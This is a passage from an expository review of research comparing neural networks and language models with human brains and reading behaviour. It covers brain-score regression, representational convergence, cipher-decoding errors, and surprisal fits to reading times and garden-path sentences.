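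Shi and colleagues also proved, in a simple mathematical model, that two networks with different objectives can learn the same order of distances but stretch the distances differently. For example, one network might place two pairs of items at distances 0.5 and 1, and the other might place the same pairs at 0.67 and 1.12. Enough data makes the networks agree on every neighbour, but not on the distances. This would explain the pattern that Gröger and colleagues found, and it suggests that both views could be right at different levels of detail. But the proof covers an idealised case, and some of the theory's predictions failed on real networks that did not meet its assumptions.

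### From artificial networks to people

Artificial networks could have similar representations for reasons that don't apply to people. Most of the models in these studies learned by gradient descent, many are Transformers, and much of their data came from the internet. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build human-like systems, and that they prefer designs that run well on existing chips.

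The choice of test items also affects how closely two networks' representations agree. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the trained model and the data it receives, so the model alone is unlikely to explain the agreement. If half the test images are dogs and half are cars, almost any competent network will place the dog images near each other. In the vision and language tests, people also chose the photos and wrote the captions.

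A high score also doesn't establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this objection to the Platonic hypothesis and calls it the disjunction problem. Two networks might both group photos of cows together, one because it detects cows and the other because it detects grass. Their neighbours would match on ordinary photos but differ on a photo of a cow on a beach. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to account for how systems use their representations in tasks.

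Still, the overlap between vision and language models is indirect evidence about people. Some of the vision models, such as DINOv2, learned from photos without labels or captions, so they could not have copied human descriptions. The language models learned from text written by people who can see. When the two kinds group things alike, a network that learned from photos partly matches how people write about what they see. But the match is modest, averaging 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, and it could come from broad categories.

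Huh and colleagues compared networks with people more directly in an experiment with colours. They built one map of colours from how often pixels of two colours appear close together in photos, and others from how language models encode colour words. Both kinds of map roughly resembled a standard map of how similar colours look to people. The photo map is more interesting because it used no human descriptions, so copying from text can't explain the resemblance. But the language maps covered only 20 colours, and colour is a simple domain with few dimensions.

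Agreement among networks makes it more plausible that a representation is shaped by the data rather than by one particular design, but only measurements of people can establish that the human brain shares it. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if the Platonic hypothesis is right and the brain shares the same representation, then larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models trained on both images and text should all match brain activity more closely.

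## Whether language models resemble the human brain inside

To test whether a language model encodes a story as people do, researchers play the story to people in a brain scanner, give the same text to the model, and measure how well the model's internal activity predicts the recorded brain activity. They call the result a brain score. A good score means the model contains some of the information that drives activity in the brain, but it is much weaker evidence about the steps either one takes to process the story.

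### How researchers calculate a brain score

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used functional MRI (fMRI) recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince*, 49 in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French. The technique tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of nerve activity. The scanner took an image every two seconds, and the researchers averaged the signal within each of 416 brain regions.

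They gave the text to BERT, an early Transformer that processes a whole sentence at once, and recorded 768 numbers per word at each layer. Blood flow lags behind nerve activity by several seconds, so they spread each word's numbers over the seconds after it, following a standard response curve. They then looked for weights $w_k$ that turn the model's values $x_{t,k}$ at time $t$ into a prediction of one region's signal $y_t$:

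$\hat{y}_t = \sum_{k=1}^{768} w_k \, x_{t,k}$

Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

$\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2 + \alpha \sum_k w_k^2$

where $\alpha$ sets the penalty on large weights. With 768 weights and only about 2,500 images to fit them to, regression without a penalty would fit a lot of noise.

The recording consisted of nine runs of about ten minutes each. The researchers fitted the weights on eight runs, predicted the signal in the ninth, and correlated the prediction with the real signal. They did this for each run in turn, and the brain score is the average of the nine correlations. Holding out whole runs matters because images taken seconds apart are very similar. If a study splits neighbouring images between the training and test sets, the regression can score well just by interpolating between training images.

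Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because scans are noisy. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, for instance by testing how well other people's recordings match one person's. If the ceiling is 0.2, a raw score of 0.1 is half of the most any model could achieve, and some studies would report it as 50%. Raw scores are often tiny. In the *Little Prince* study, the average correlation for the best-predicted brain network peaked at 0.038, which corresponds to about 0.14% of the variation in the signal before adjusting for noise.

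The regression can also mix the model's values in any proportions. In the terms of Yamins and Nayebi's theorems, it tests only for weak alignment, and only in one direction. It can succeed even if the model's units don't correspond to anything in the brain, or if the model doesn't use the information that the regression finds.

The first influential results came out in 2021 and 2022. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that Transformers predicted brain recordings better than older models that give each word a fixed vector, and that models better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the recordings better. Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in patients' brains and found that GPT-2's vectors, which depend on context, predicted activity at more electrodes than fixed word vectors did, although the fixed vectors still predicted activity at many. Charlotte Caucheteux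 and Jean-Rémi King, among others, reported that context helped most in regions that handle higher-level language. Many researchers concluded that models and brains share a way of processing language, perhaps because both predict upcoming words.

### Brain similarity in 630 models

If different learners converge as they improve, better models should resemble the brain more closely. Shen, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025), using 594 vision models and 36 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. In 2026, they presented the results at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as evidence of convergent evolution, like that of the camera eye.

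The scans came from four people who had each looked at thousands of photos. The vision models received the photos and the language models received captions. Shen and colleagues compared models and brains with a version of CKA rather than a regression. They scored each model by its average similarity to the 5% of brain regions it matched best, measured three-quarters of the way through its layers. This score correlated with performance on standard benchmarks at 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models.

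The higher figure is weaker evidence about language than it seems, because the people in the scanner were looking at photos, not reading captions. The conference version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* therefore describes the language result as a match in visual meaning. Model size is another concern, because larger models do better on benchmarks and usually have wider layers, which can inflate CKA. The large number of photos should limit this effect. Many of the 36 language models also belong to a few families, such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, so they aren't 36 independent cases.

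Another result from the study fits the difference view better. When Shen and colleagues grouped the models by which brain regions they matched, the groups divided mainly by architecture. Better models may become more brain-like overall while each architecture keeps its own pattern of resemblance.

Shen and colleagues also followed some models through training. In the Pythia language models, brain similarity began to rise within the first 1% of training and levelled off at about 10%. Scores on two language tests reached half their maximum only after that point. In their 2025 preprint, Shen and colleagues suggested that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards good performance. In the conference version, they more cautiously call them an early correlate of learning. There they rely on Granger tests, which check whether the past values of one series improve forecasts of a second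 series beyond what the second's own past values can predict. Brain similarity predicted later performance more reliably than performance predicted later brain similarity.

But we would expect the same order if models learned roughly what words mean before they learned to use those meanings in tests. Brain similarity would then rise before performance does, even if good performance required nothing specific to brains. In the middle layers, similarity fell somewhat after the first 10% of training, while performance was still improving.

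### Fixed word vectors do as well

The *Little Prince* study tested several explanations of brain scores. BERT predicted brain activity in all three languages, in largely the same regions. If this happened because the model and the brain go through similar stages, early layers should best predict regions that handle sound, and later layers should best predict regions that combine meaning over time. Yang and colleagues found no such progression. Most pairs of layers predicted most regions about equally well, even though the layers' representations grew less similar the further apart they were. A region's best layer in one language also did not predict its best layer in another. GPT-2 gave similar results. Mistral, a larger model, showed clearer differences between layers in some regions, but no orderly progression either.

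The researchers then compared BERT with FastText, which stores one fixed vector for each word. FastText gives "bat" the same vector in a story about baseball as in one about a cave. Even so, its average brain score was higher than BERT's in all three languages. This is a serious problem for treating brain scores as evidence of shared steps, because FastText does not process sentences at all. It only looks up each word's vector, much as a person looks up a product in the printed multiplication table.

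Context did help, since in 46 regions BERT's last layer predicted some activity that its context-free input vectors could not. The comparison with FastText also put BERT at a disadvantage, because BERT received only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, from a children's story with simple grammar. Context might matter more in a text with more ambiguity and connections across longer passages.

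Prediction did not explain the scores either. The researchers calculated surprisal at each layer as if that layer had to produce the final answer. Surprisal fell steadily through the network and dropped sharply at the end, while the brain scores followed a different curve. The researchers also estimated the effective number of directions in which each layer's activity varies, a measure of how far the layer compresses its input, but this did not match the scores either. Their preferred explanation is that the scores mostly reflect word meanings carried from layer to layer. The brain may still predict words, but a high brain score is not good evidence that it does.

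The primary auditory cortex, which handles sound, was the best-predicted region. BERT receives only the story's text, so part of its score there may come from something that accompanies the words, such as how quickly the narrator speaks.

### Removing brain-like information

Correlations can't show whether a model needs the information it shares with the brain. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tried to find out by removing that information. They attached a component to each of three small models (BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion weights), and it learned to predict brain activity from the model's last layer. The brain recordings came from people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio programme.

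Training improved the extra component in the usual way but reversed the sign of its gradient before passing it back to the model. The component therefore got better at finding brain-related information, while the model changed in ways that made that information harder to find. The model also continued to train on predicting words. The control models went through the same procedure with the brain images in shuffled order, so there was no real connection between text and brain activity to remove. Merlin and Toneva compared a pair of models only if the first had become significantly worse at predicting brain activity and the two did not differ significantly in predicting words.

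They then used probes to test what each model encoded about language, on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and discourse. The control models won significantly more often. This result was clear for BERT and Llama but weak for GPT-2, where it just missed significance on the *Harry Potter* data (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the radio stories because the procedure had removed less. When the researchers averaged across models, the difference was not significant for any single area of language. In contrast, models trained to predict the brain better beat the controls in every setting, although the original models, with no extra training, still did better than the brain-trained models in some.

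Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for strong linguistic ability. A more modest explanation is that predicting brain activity and doing well on linguistic tests depend on some of the same information. For example, brain activity differs between nouns and verbs, so removing from a model all the information that predicts brain activity also removes information about which words are nouns. The model will then do badly on a test about nouns, whether or not it ever processed them as people do.

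The control condition also produced a result that favours the difference view. The damaged models predicted held-out words from the stories about as well as the controls, although they encoded less of what the brain encodes. This is an example of the argument's first premise, that different internals can meet the same objective about equally well. But the prediction test was narrow, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that the models were equally good.

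### Learning by prediction or by feedback

Researchers can also change a model's training objective while keeping its architecture the same. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 102 adults spent a week learning Brocanto2, an invented language with a small vocabulary for describing board game moves. They judged whether sentences were grammatical and got feedback after each answer. The researchers scanned their brains on the first day and compared the scans with two-layer Transformers trained on the same language with different objectives.

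| How the model learned | Success at its own task | Match to people's brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 91% of the sentences it generated were grammatical | Largest share, in nearly the same places each time the researchers retrained it |
| Labels for right and wrong sentences | 100% of judgements correct | Smaller, and in different places each time |
| Both | 96% and 97% | Little beyond the first two, in early sensory and motor areas |
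| Reward for correct judgements | 96% of judgements correct, on average | None that was significant |

The people were learning from feedback, yet the model that only predicted words matched their brain activity best. The task a learner performs is therefore a poor guide to which objective will produce similar representations. The objective clearly did affect the models' internals, which fits the difference view: the correlation between the prediction and feedback models' representations was only about 0.08 in each layer.

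One possible reason is that predicting every word of a sentence requires much more detail than deciding whether it is grammatical. A model that only judges grammaticality can ignore most of what it reads. The scans also date from the first day, when people knew little of the grammar, so part of the match may reflect the words rather than the grammar.

The feedback model was more useful for explaining differences between learners. The researchers built a model of each person from their early answers, and its predictions of how the person would score on new sentences on day seven correlated with the real scores at 0.27. Adding the part of the brain activity that resembled the feedback model raised the correlation to 0.43, while adding the part that resembled the prediction model brought no significant improvement. People may use both kinds of signal, and feedback may matter more for how well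 each person ends up doing.

The model in the last row of the table learned from reward alone, starting from random weights, whereas developers use reinforcement learning on LLMs only after pretraining. Its result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes LLMs less like people.

### Four learning rules in vision

In vision, researchers can train the same small network with different update rules, including some that a brain could plausibly use. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compares four of these rules. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate gradients for gradient descent. Feedback alignment sends the errors back through fixed random connections. Predictive coding adjusts weights to reduce each layer's error in predicting the layer below. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) adjusts a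 connection according to which of the two cells it joins fires first.

The networks learned to sort tiny images into ten categories. Leutenegger then showed them 720 photos that three people had seen in a scanner. For every pair of photos, Leutenegger calculated how differently each network responded to the two, then correlated these differences with those in the people's brain activity. The table gives the results for the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a region involved in recognising objects.

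| Learning rule | Accuracy on new images | Match to LOC |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75% | 0.008 |
| STDP | 57% | 0.004 |
| Predictive coding | 57% | 0.004 |
| Feedback alignment | 39% | 0.004 |
| No training | 10% | −0.003 |

Three of the rules matched LOC significantly better than no training did, and feedback alignment was borderline. No two trained networks differed significantly. The data are too noisy to conclude that training matters and the rule doesn't, which would support the convergence view. Even the match between one person and the average of the other two was only 0.018. The trained networks also differed greatly in skill, and the last layers of the STDP and predictive coding networks learned by backpropagation.

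The results for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, show how easily such comparisons can go wrong. The untrained network matched V1 better than the one trained by backpropagation, by 0.053 to 0.022, when the networks saw the photos at 224 pixels. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026), the gap disappeared at 32 pixels, the size of their training images, so it isn't good evidence that architecture alone makes a network brain-like or that training makes it less so. Each photo's average brightness, a single number, matched V1 as well as the untrained network did.

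A further reanalysis, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (Leutenegger, 2026), traced most of the remaining advantage to a pattern of activity common to all the photos. Suppose three voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain scan, respond to every photo with about 10, 5 and 0. One photo changes this to 11, 4 and 0, and another to 9, 6 and 0. The two photos have exactly opposite effects, so their correlation should be −1, but it is 0.94 if the common pattern isn't removed. Removing the common pattern cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005.

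When Leutenegger used ridge regression instead, the trained network scored higher than the untrained one, both in the original data and for all eight people in a second dataset. Some other similarity measures still gave the untrained network a higher score. A simple measure of brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks, so these comparisons are weak evidence about which network learned to see as people do. The reanalysis meets one standard for a fair test, since Leutenegger wrote down 88 predictions beforehand and reported that 24 of them had failed.

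Leutenegger (2026), in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment Across Biologically Plausible Learning*, first reported a related result about learning rules, that predictive coding and STDP preserved a network's match to V1 much better than backpropagation did, but a software fault had caused the difference. With the fault repaired, predictive coding reduced the match more than backpropagation did. Predictive coding had also barely changed the first layer's weights and never updated the third layer's, so the experiment hardly tested it as a way of learning.

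Colin Conwell and colleagues made a much larger comparison, of 224 vision models (first released under a title beginning *What can 1.8 billion regressions tell us*). They looked for sets of models that differed in only one respect. The choice of training images made the most difference to how well models predicted responses in the visual cortex, while architecture and objective made little. This suggests that sharing training images can matter more than large differences in design. But they also found that models with clearly different representations could predict brain responses about equally well, and warned that the standard methods may be too flexible to tell such models apart.

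### A shared workspace

A model might also resemble the brain in how its parts share information. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace of limited capacity that all of them can use. If you notice that a kettle is boiling, for example, you can talk about it, remember it or turn it off. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported signs of a global workspace in language models.

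This kind of resemblance is coarse, because it concerns only functional organisation. Two systems could both have a workspace and still encode its contents differently or use them in different steps. A Transformer's design also produces part of the resemblance almost automatically, because each layer adds its results to a running vector that every later layer can read. A limit on how much the workspace can hold would be better evidence, since nothing in that design obviously requires pieces of information to compete for entry. The strongest evidence would be that changing one item in the workspace altered the model's performance on many unrelated tasks.

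Even a complete match would leave the question of consciousness open. Ned Block, who devised the lookup machine, has long distinguished what an experience feels like from the availability of information for reasoning and speech, which a workspace provides.

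## Errors and word predictions compared with those of people

If training shapes how a model works inside, someone who knows the training should be able to predict some of the model's mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text would do better when the correct answer is probable text, when the task is common online and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable. None of these factors should matter when a fixed rule determines the answer.

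### Likely and unlikely answers

One of their eleven tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and starts again at A after Z. With a shift of 12, "Well" becomes "Iqxx". Decoding it means moving each letter back 12 places, and the procedure is the same for any message. But on simple ciphers like this, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

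One of GPT-4's errors suggests how this happens. It decoded a message that meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The first letter, the comma and the lengths of the first four words are right, but the rest is a different sentence. A person who shifted each letter back 11 places by mistake would have started with "Xfmm". GPT-4 seems to have combined partial information about the letters with strong expectations about English. Suppose the evidence from the letters favours the right word over a wrong one by 10 to 1, but the wrong word is 20 times more likely in that position. The wrong word is then twice as likely overall.

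| What varied | Task | GPT-4 in the likely or common case | GPT-4 in the unlikely or rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | Decoding a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Probability of the answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| How common the task is | Translating into Pig Latin, a children's word game with several versions | 42% | 23% |
| Probability of the input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

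How common a task is also affects GPT-4's arithmetic. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

The difference view needs predictions like these, which start from facts about learning and could have failed. But McCoy and colleagues derived them from pretraining alone and left later training for future work. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On ciphers, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare tasks, possibly because both had become too easy, but a gap appeared on harder versions. When every word in a list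 began with "i", for example, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

The number of tokens in o1's hidden reasoning gives a second measure of difficulty, like a person's response time. Decoding letter by letter takes as many steps for an unlikely sentence as for a likely one of the same length, but o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. When it formed acronyms, it was right 100% of the time using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second, but using the second letter took far more tokens. o1 may still have decoded letter by letter at times and spent the extra tokens checking answers that looked odd.

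So training for reasoning weakened the effects without removing them, as we would expect if both stages of training affect how the model behaves. But o1 dates from 2024, and we can't infer from its scores how large the effects are in the much stronger models of 2026. A model that runs a short program to decode the cipher would avoid the problem altogether.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that we should evaluate LLMs as a distinct type of system, not as if they were people. But their results separate the two views only if people don't show the same effects, and GPT-4's scores alone can't show whether they do. Expectations affect people's performance too. Proofreaders miss misprints because they see the word they expect, and most people remember a sentence better than the same words in random order. Someone reversing a list of words mentally would probably do better if the result was a sentence.

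With pencil and paper, people could decode a cipher one letter at a time, so the probability of the message should matter much less. A fair comparison would give people and models the same messages and the same chance to write down their working. If people's errors were mostly misspelt words and models' errors were mostly fluent but wrong sentences, that would be decent evidence that they process the messages differently, even if both were equally accurate.

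The advantage for common tasks is weaker evidence of a difference between models and people, because practice helps people too. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. Most people have practised neither and would find them about equally hard, but someone who had used a shift of 13 for years might well show the same gap as GPT-4.

### From surprisal to reading times

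People's reading depends on how probable words are, and researchers can compare people and models on the same texts. They measure probability as surprisal, usually in bits, so that each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. If a model reads "I purchased a" and gives "banana" a probability of 1/256 and "cassowary" (a large flightless bird) 1/65,536, their surprisals are 8 and 16 bits.

According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed, the effort of reading a word rises in proportion to its surprisal. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) cites an estimate that readers spend roughly two milliseconds longer on a word for each additional bit of its surprisal in GPT-2. A reader should therefore spend about 16 milliseconds longer on "cassowary" than on "banana".

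Before they had good language models, researchers estimated these probabilities by asking people to complete sentences. Oh and Linzen (2025) point out in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that comparing two unlikely words this way would take many millions of participants. A model gives a probability for every word immediately, but using it to test surprisal theory also tests whether the model's probabilities match people's expectations.

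To measure reading times, researchers track people's eyes or have them press a key to reveal each word. They then fit an equation such as

$\text{RT}_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_t + \beta_2 s_{t-1} + \beta_3 s_{t-2} + \text{controls}$

where $\text{RT}_t$ is the time spent on word $t$ and $s_t$ is its surprisal. The two previous words are included because a difficult word often slows the reader on the next one. The controls are the length and frequency of all three words, since people take longer over long and rare words in any context. The researchers fit the equation with and without $s_t$ and compare the log-likelihoods, meaning the logarithm of the probability (strictly, the probability density) that each version gives to the observed times. The more $s_t$ raises the log-likelihood, the better the model's surprisal fits people's reading.

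### Better predictions, worse fit

In early studies, models that predicted text better also fitted people's reading times better. From around 2022, studies of larger Transformers found the reverse. In the Pythia family of models, the fit peaked after about two billion tokens of training and then declined, although the models kept getting better at predicting text. Larger models also fitted worse than smaller ones.

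LLMs are now much better than people at guessing the next word, and the convergence view makes no clear prediction about models that exceed human skill. The reversal is therefore not clear evidence against the view, but it does count against the idea that better prediction always brings a model's expectations closer to ours.

Brain scans offer another measure besides reading times. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, tested 17 models from three families on two sets of scans, one from 78 people listening to stories and the other from two small groups reading short passages. In both sets, surprisal from larger models fitted activity in the brain's language network significantly worse than surprisal from smaller models. The trend was looser than for reading times, and in the second set it lost significance when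 the researchers averaged the scans across people.

Other researchers have found that larger models predict brain activity better, but they used the models' internal activity instead of surprisal. The two results are compatible, because a larger model could encode more of what the brain encodes and still make word predictions that are less like people's.

### Knowing and remembering too much

Oh and Linzen think LLMs predict reading times poorly because their memory is superhuman. This includes long-term memory of the training text. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", an LLM gives "Tupelo" a high probability, while many readers have never learned this fact or have forgotten it. One study found that proper names were much more predictable to LLMs than to readers, and that the mismatch was worse for larger models. The same may be true of idioms and famous documents.

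Experiments on training data support this explanation. Another study found that some training on biology and physics textbooks helped models predict how readers with that expertise read, but too much made the predictions worse. The training objective may add to the problem because it rewards a model for giving the exact next word a high probability, whereas people seem to have broader expectations based on meaning. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis was born may still half expect the name of any plausible city.

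If superhuman knowledge is the whole explanation, the mismatch is weak evidence of different processing. A devoted Elvis fan would also find "Tupelo" much less surprising than other readers do, but we would not conclude that the fan reads by a different method.

Superhuman short-term memory is more relevant to processing. A Transformer can look up any earlier word in its context exactly, while people soon forget the exact wording. When a passage is repeated, LLMs give the repeated words probabilities close to 1. People predict them less accurately, and their reading doesn't speed up as much as it would if they remembered every word.

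People also confuse similar items in memory. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers struggle to work out that the rat ate the malt, and they slow down at "ate". LLM surprisal doesn't predict this slowdown well, perhaps because a Transformer can retrieve several earlier words in parallel without mixing them up. If so, people and LLMs would differ in how they find a verb's subject, even if they represent the sentence's grammar in the same way.

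Oh and Linzen describe this evidence as preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts in which nobody controlled what readers knew or had to remember. They propose asking readers which facts they know and comparing the answers with their reading times. If the mismatch disappeared for facts that readers knew well, that would strongly support the long-term memory explanation.

### Predictions from the last word or two

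LLMs may also fit reading times badly because the eyes move on before the brain has made full use of the context. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, argue that reading times mainly reflect simple statistics about neighbouring words. An n-gram model estimates a word's probability from how often short sequences of words occur. For example, a bigram model estimates the probability of "a" after "purchased" by dividing the count of "purchased a" in a large body of text by the count of "purchased". It ignores everything before "purchased".

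Michaelov and Levy's argument starts from the timing of reading. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain needs at least 110 milliseconds to prepare an eye movement. They calculate that a typical reader starts preparing to leave a word no later than about 450 milliseconds after first looking at the previous word. At that point, the brain is still activating the previous word's meaning and has not yet started fitting it into the sentence. The reader may therefore have to rely on an incomplete version of the context.

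They tested this on eye movements from 470 people reading short passages and 14 people reading a novel. Surprisal correlated best with reading times when it was based on a word's frequency or on the previous word, and progressively worse when it was based on longer sequences. They then followed three families of neural models through training. The models' fit to reading times rose and fell with their similarity to a bigram model. For the time readers first spent on a word, the correlation between fit and similarity was at least 0.96 in every family and both datasets.

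Anything else that peaks at the same stage of training would also correlate with reading times, so such a high correlation doesn't prove that people use bigrams. Michaelov and Levy don't claim that people use only bigrams, and they point out that more powerful models predict some other measures of language processing better. If the eyes move too early to reflect everything the brain predicts, a worse fit to reading times is not good evidence that large models understand sentences differently from people. However, their timing argument doesn't explain why larger models also fitted Lin and Schuler's brain scans worse, because the brain's response to a word can continue after the eyes move.

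The simpler predictions that fit reading times may still exist inside large models. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, passed the activity at each layer straight to the model's output stage, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. They did this for 21 models with up to 66 billion weights, on 15 sets of human data. The table gives the gain in log-likelihood for three of those data sets, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged across models.

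| Human measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the eyes first spend on a word | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| Time until a key press reveals the next word | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Time to choose which of two words continues the sentence | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |

Early and middle layers fitted the first two measures best, while the last layers were best for the slower, more deliberate choice task. With each model's best layer, larger models generally fitted the data as well as smaller ones or better. One dataset from the choice task was an exception, and in a follow-up with multilingual models, larger models still fitted worse in several languages.

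Picking the best layer gives deep models more chances to score well, the same problem that affected comparisons between networks. But for many of the large models, about 80% of the layers beat the best last-layer score of any model in the same family, so the result didn't depend on one layer that happened to score well.

Early layers also made predictions closer to a bigram model's, which fits Michaelov and Levy's explanation. "Human-like" may therefore be too strong a description of these layers. A large model's predictions may at some stage be about as crude as those that guide our eyes, but people and models may still process the sentence differently afterwards.

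### Giving models a fading memory

If perfect memory makes LLMs unlike people, a more human memory should make them fit better. Several studies have found that it does when researchers take a trained model and restrict its access to earlier words. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, instead built the restriction into training. They weakened a small Transformer's attention to each earlier token according to its distance $d$. The most recent $E$ tokens kept their full strength, and beyond them the strength fell to

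$B(d) = 1 - \left(\dfrac{d - E + 1}{n - E}\right)^{1/(e\alpha)}$

where $n$ is the length of text the model can take in, $e$ is about 2.718 and $\alpha$ sets the rate of decay. In their main experiments, $E$ was 10 tokens and $\alpha$ was 2. If $n$ were 210, attention would fall to 62% for a token 10 places back, 34% at 30 places and 12% at 110.

The models in each pair started with the same random weights and saw the same text in the same order, so they differed only in memory. The training texts contained about as many words as a young child or a twelve-year-old has heard. The table shows how fading memory affected results on grammar tests and the log-likelihood of people's reading times.

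| Training text | Grammar accuracy | Fit to key-press reading times | Fit to eye movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | +1.0 percentage points | −176 | −17 |
| 100 million words | +2.3 percentage points | −98 | −18 |

Fading memory helped the models learn grammar but made them a worse match for how people read. The benefit for learning supports an old idea in cognitive science that children learn language partly because their memory is limited. This improvement in learning depended on keeping the last few words intact, since models whose memory faded from the first token predicted text worse than the controls.

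The usual explanations don't account for the worse fit to reading times. The models had learned from about as much text as a person encounters. The fit worsened most for rare words, but if the models had predicted these words too well, they should have systematically underestimated how long people spend on them, and they did not. The result also seems at odds with the n-gram explanation, because a model that relies more on recent words might be expected to fit better, though a span of several words is still much longer than a bigram.

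Two other studies found that a preference for recent words improved the fit. Thamma and Heilbron attribute the disagreement to differences in method. One study added the preference after training and adjusted it to match reading times. The other built it into training, but in a form that covers longer stretches of text and varies across the model, which makes it harder to compare with human memory. The effect of a more humanlike memory on a model's predictions will remain unclear until someone tests the methods side by side.

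Even so, these experiments give a reason not to judge similarity of cognition by counting similarities in learning. When Thamma and Heilbron made one part of a model's learning process more like the human one, the model's output became less human-like. Changing several parts together might have had a different effect.

### Garden-path sentences

Superhuman knowledge can't explain every mismatch, because LLMs also fail to predict how people read some sentences made entirely of common words. In "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", most readers first assume that the girl is feeding the lamb. At "remained", they have to reinterpret the sentence to mean that someone fed the lamb to the girl. Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence and compare it with "The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm", which has the same meaning but isn't ambiguous.

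In an experiment that Timkey and colleagues describe, people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "remained" and the next two words in the ambiguous version. GPT-2's surprisal for these words was about 4 bits higher. At two milliseconds per bit, that predicts a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small. To predict 300 milliseconds, the surprisal would have to be 150 bits higher, which means GPT-2 would have to assign the words a probability about 10^45 times lower.

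People may be able to consider fewer interpretations at once than LLMs can. Timkey and colleagues tested this with models that build explicit grammatical analyses of a sentence and keep only the $k$ most probable ones, with $k$ ranging from 1 to 1,000. Keeping fewer analyses increased the predicted slowdown, but it remained far too small, even when the researchers removed every analysis that fitted the correct reading so that the model had to follow the wrong one.

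An invented example shows why removing the right interpretation adds so little surprisal. Suppose a model gives the wrong interpretation a probability of 0.99 and the right one 0.01. The word "remained" has a probability of 0.0001 under the wrong interpretation and 0.1 under the right one. Its total probability is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.0011, which gives a surprisal of 9.8 bits. If the model considers only the wrong interpretation, the surprisal is 13.3 bits. The extra 3.5 bits predict a slowdown of about 7 milliseconds. Timkey and colleagues conclude that a full explanation probably needs another process, such as working out the sentence's structure again.

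Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, challenge the claim that surprisal can't explain the slowdown. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on people's reading times for garden-path sentences to make its surprisal predict those times better. They estimated the milliseconds per bit from words outside the difficult part of each sentence, to stop the method from simply giving each bit more weight. The table gives the share of the human slowdown that the smallest GPT-2 predicted for sentences it had not trained on, measured at the word after "remained".

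| Ambiguous sentence | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained calm | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained calm | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | 15% | 73% |

After training only on sentences like the first, the model also predicted much larger slowdowns for the other two kinds, so it had learned more than a list of difficult sentences. It also fitted people's reading of ordinary text better than before. It got worse at predicting text, but only by about 0.6 bits per token on a set of stories, and its accuracy on a grammar test fell from 82% to 80%.

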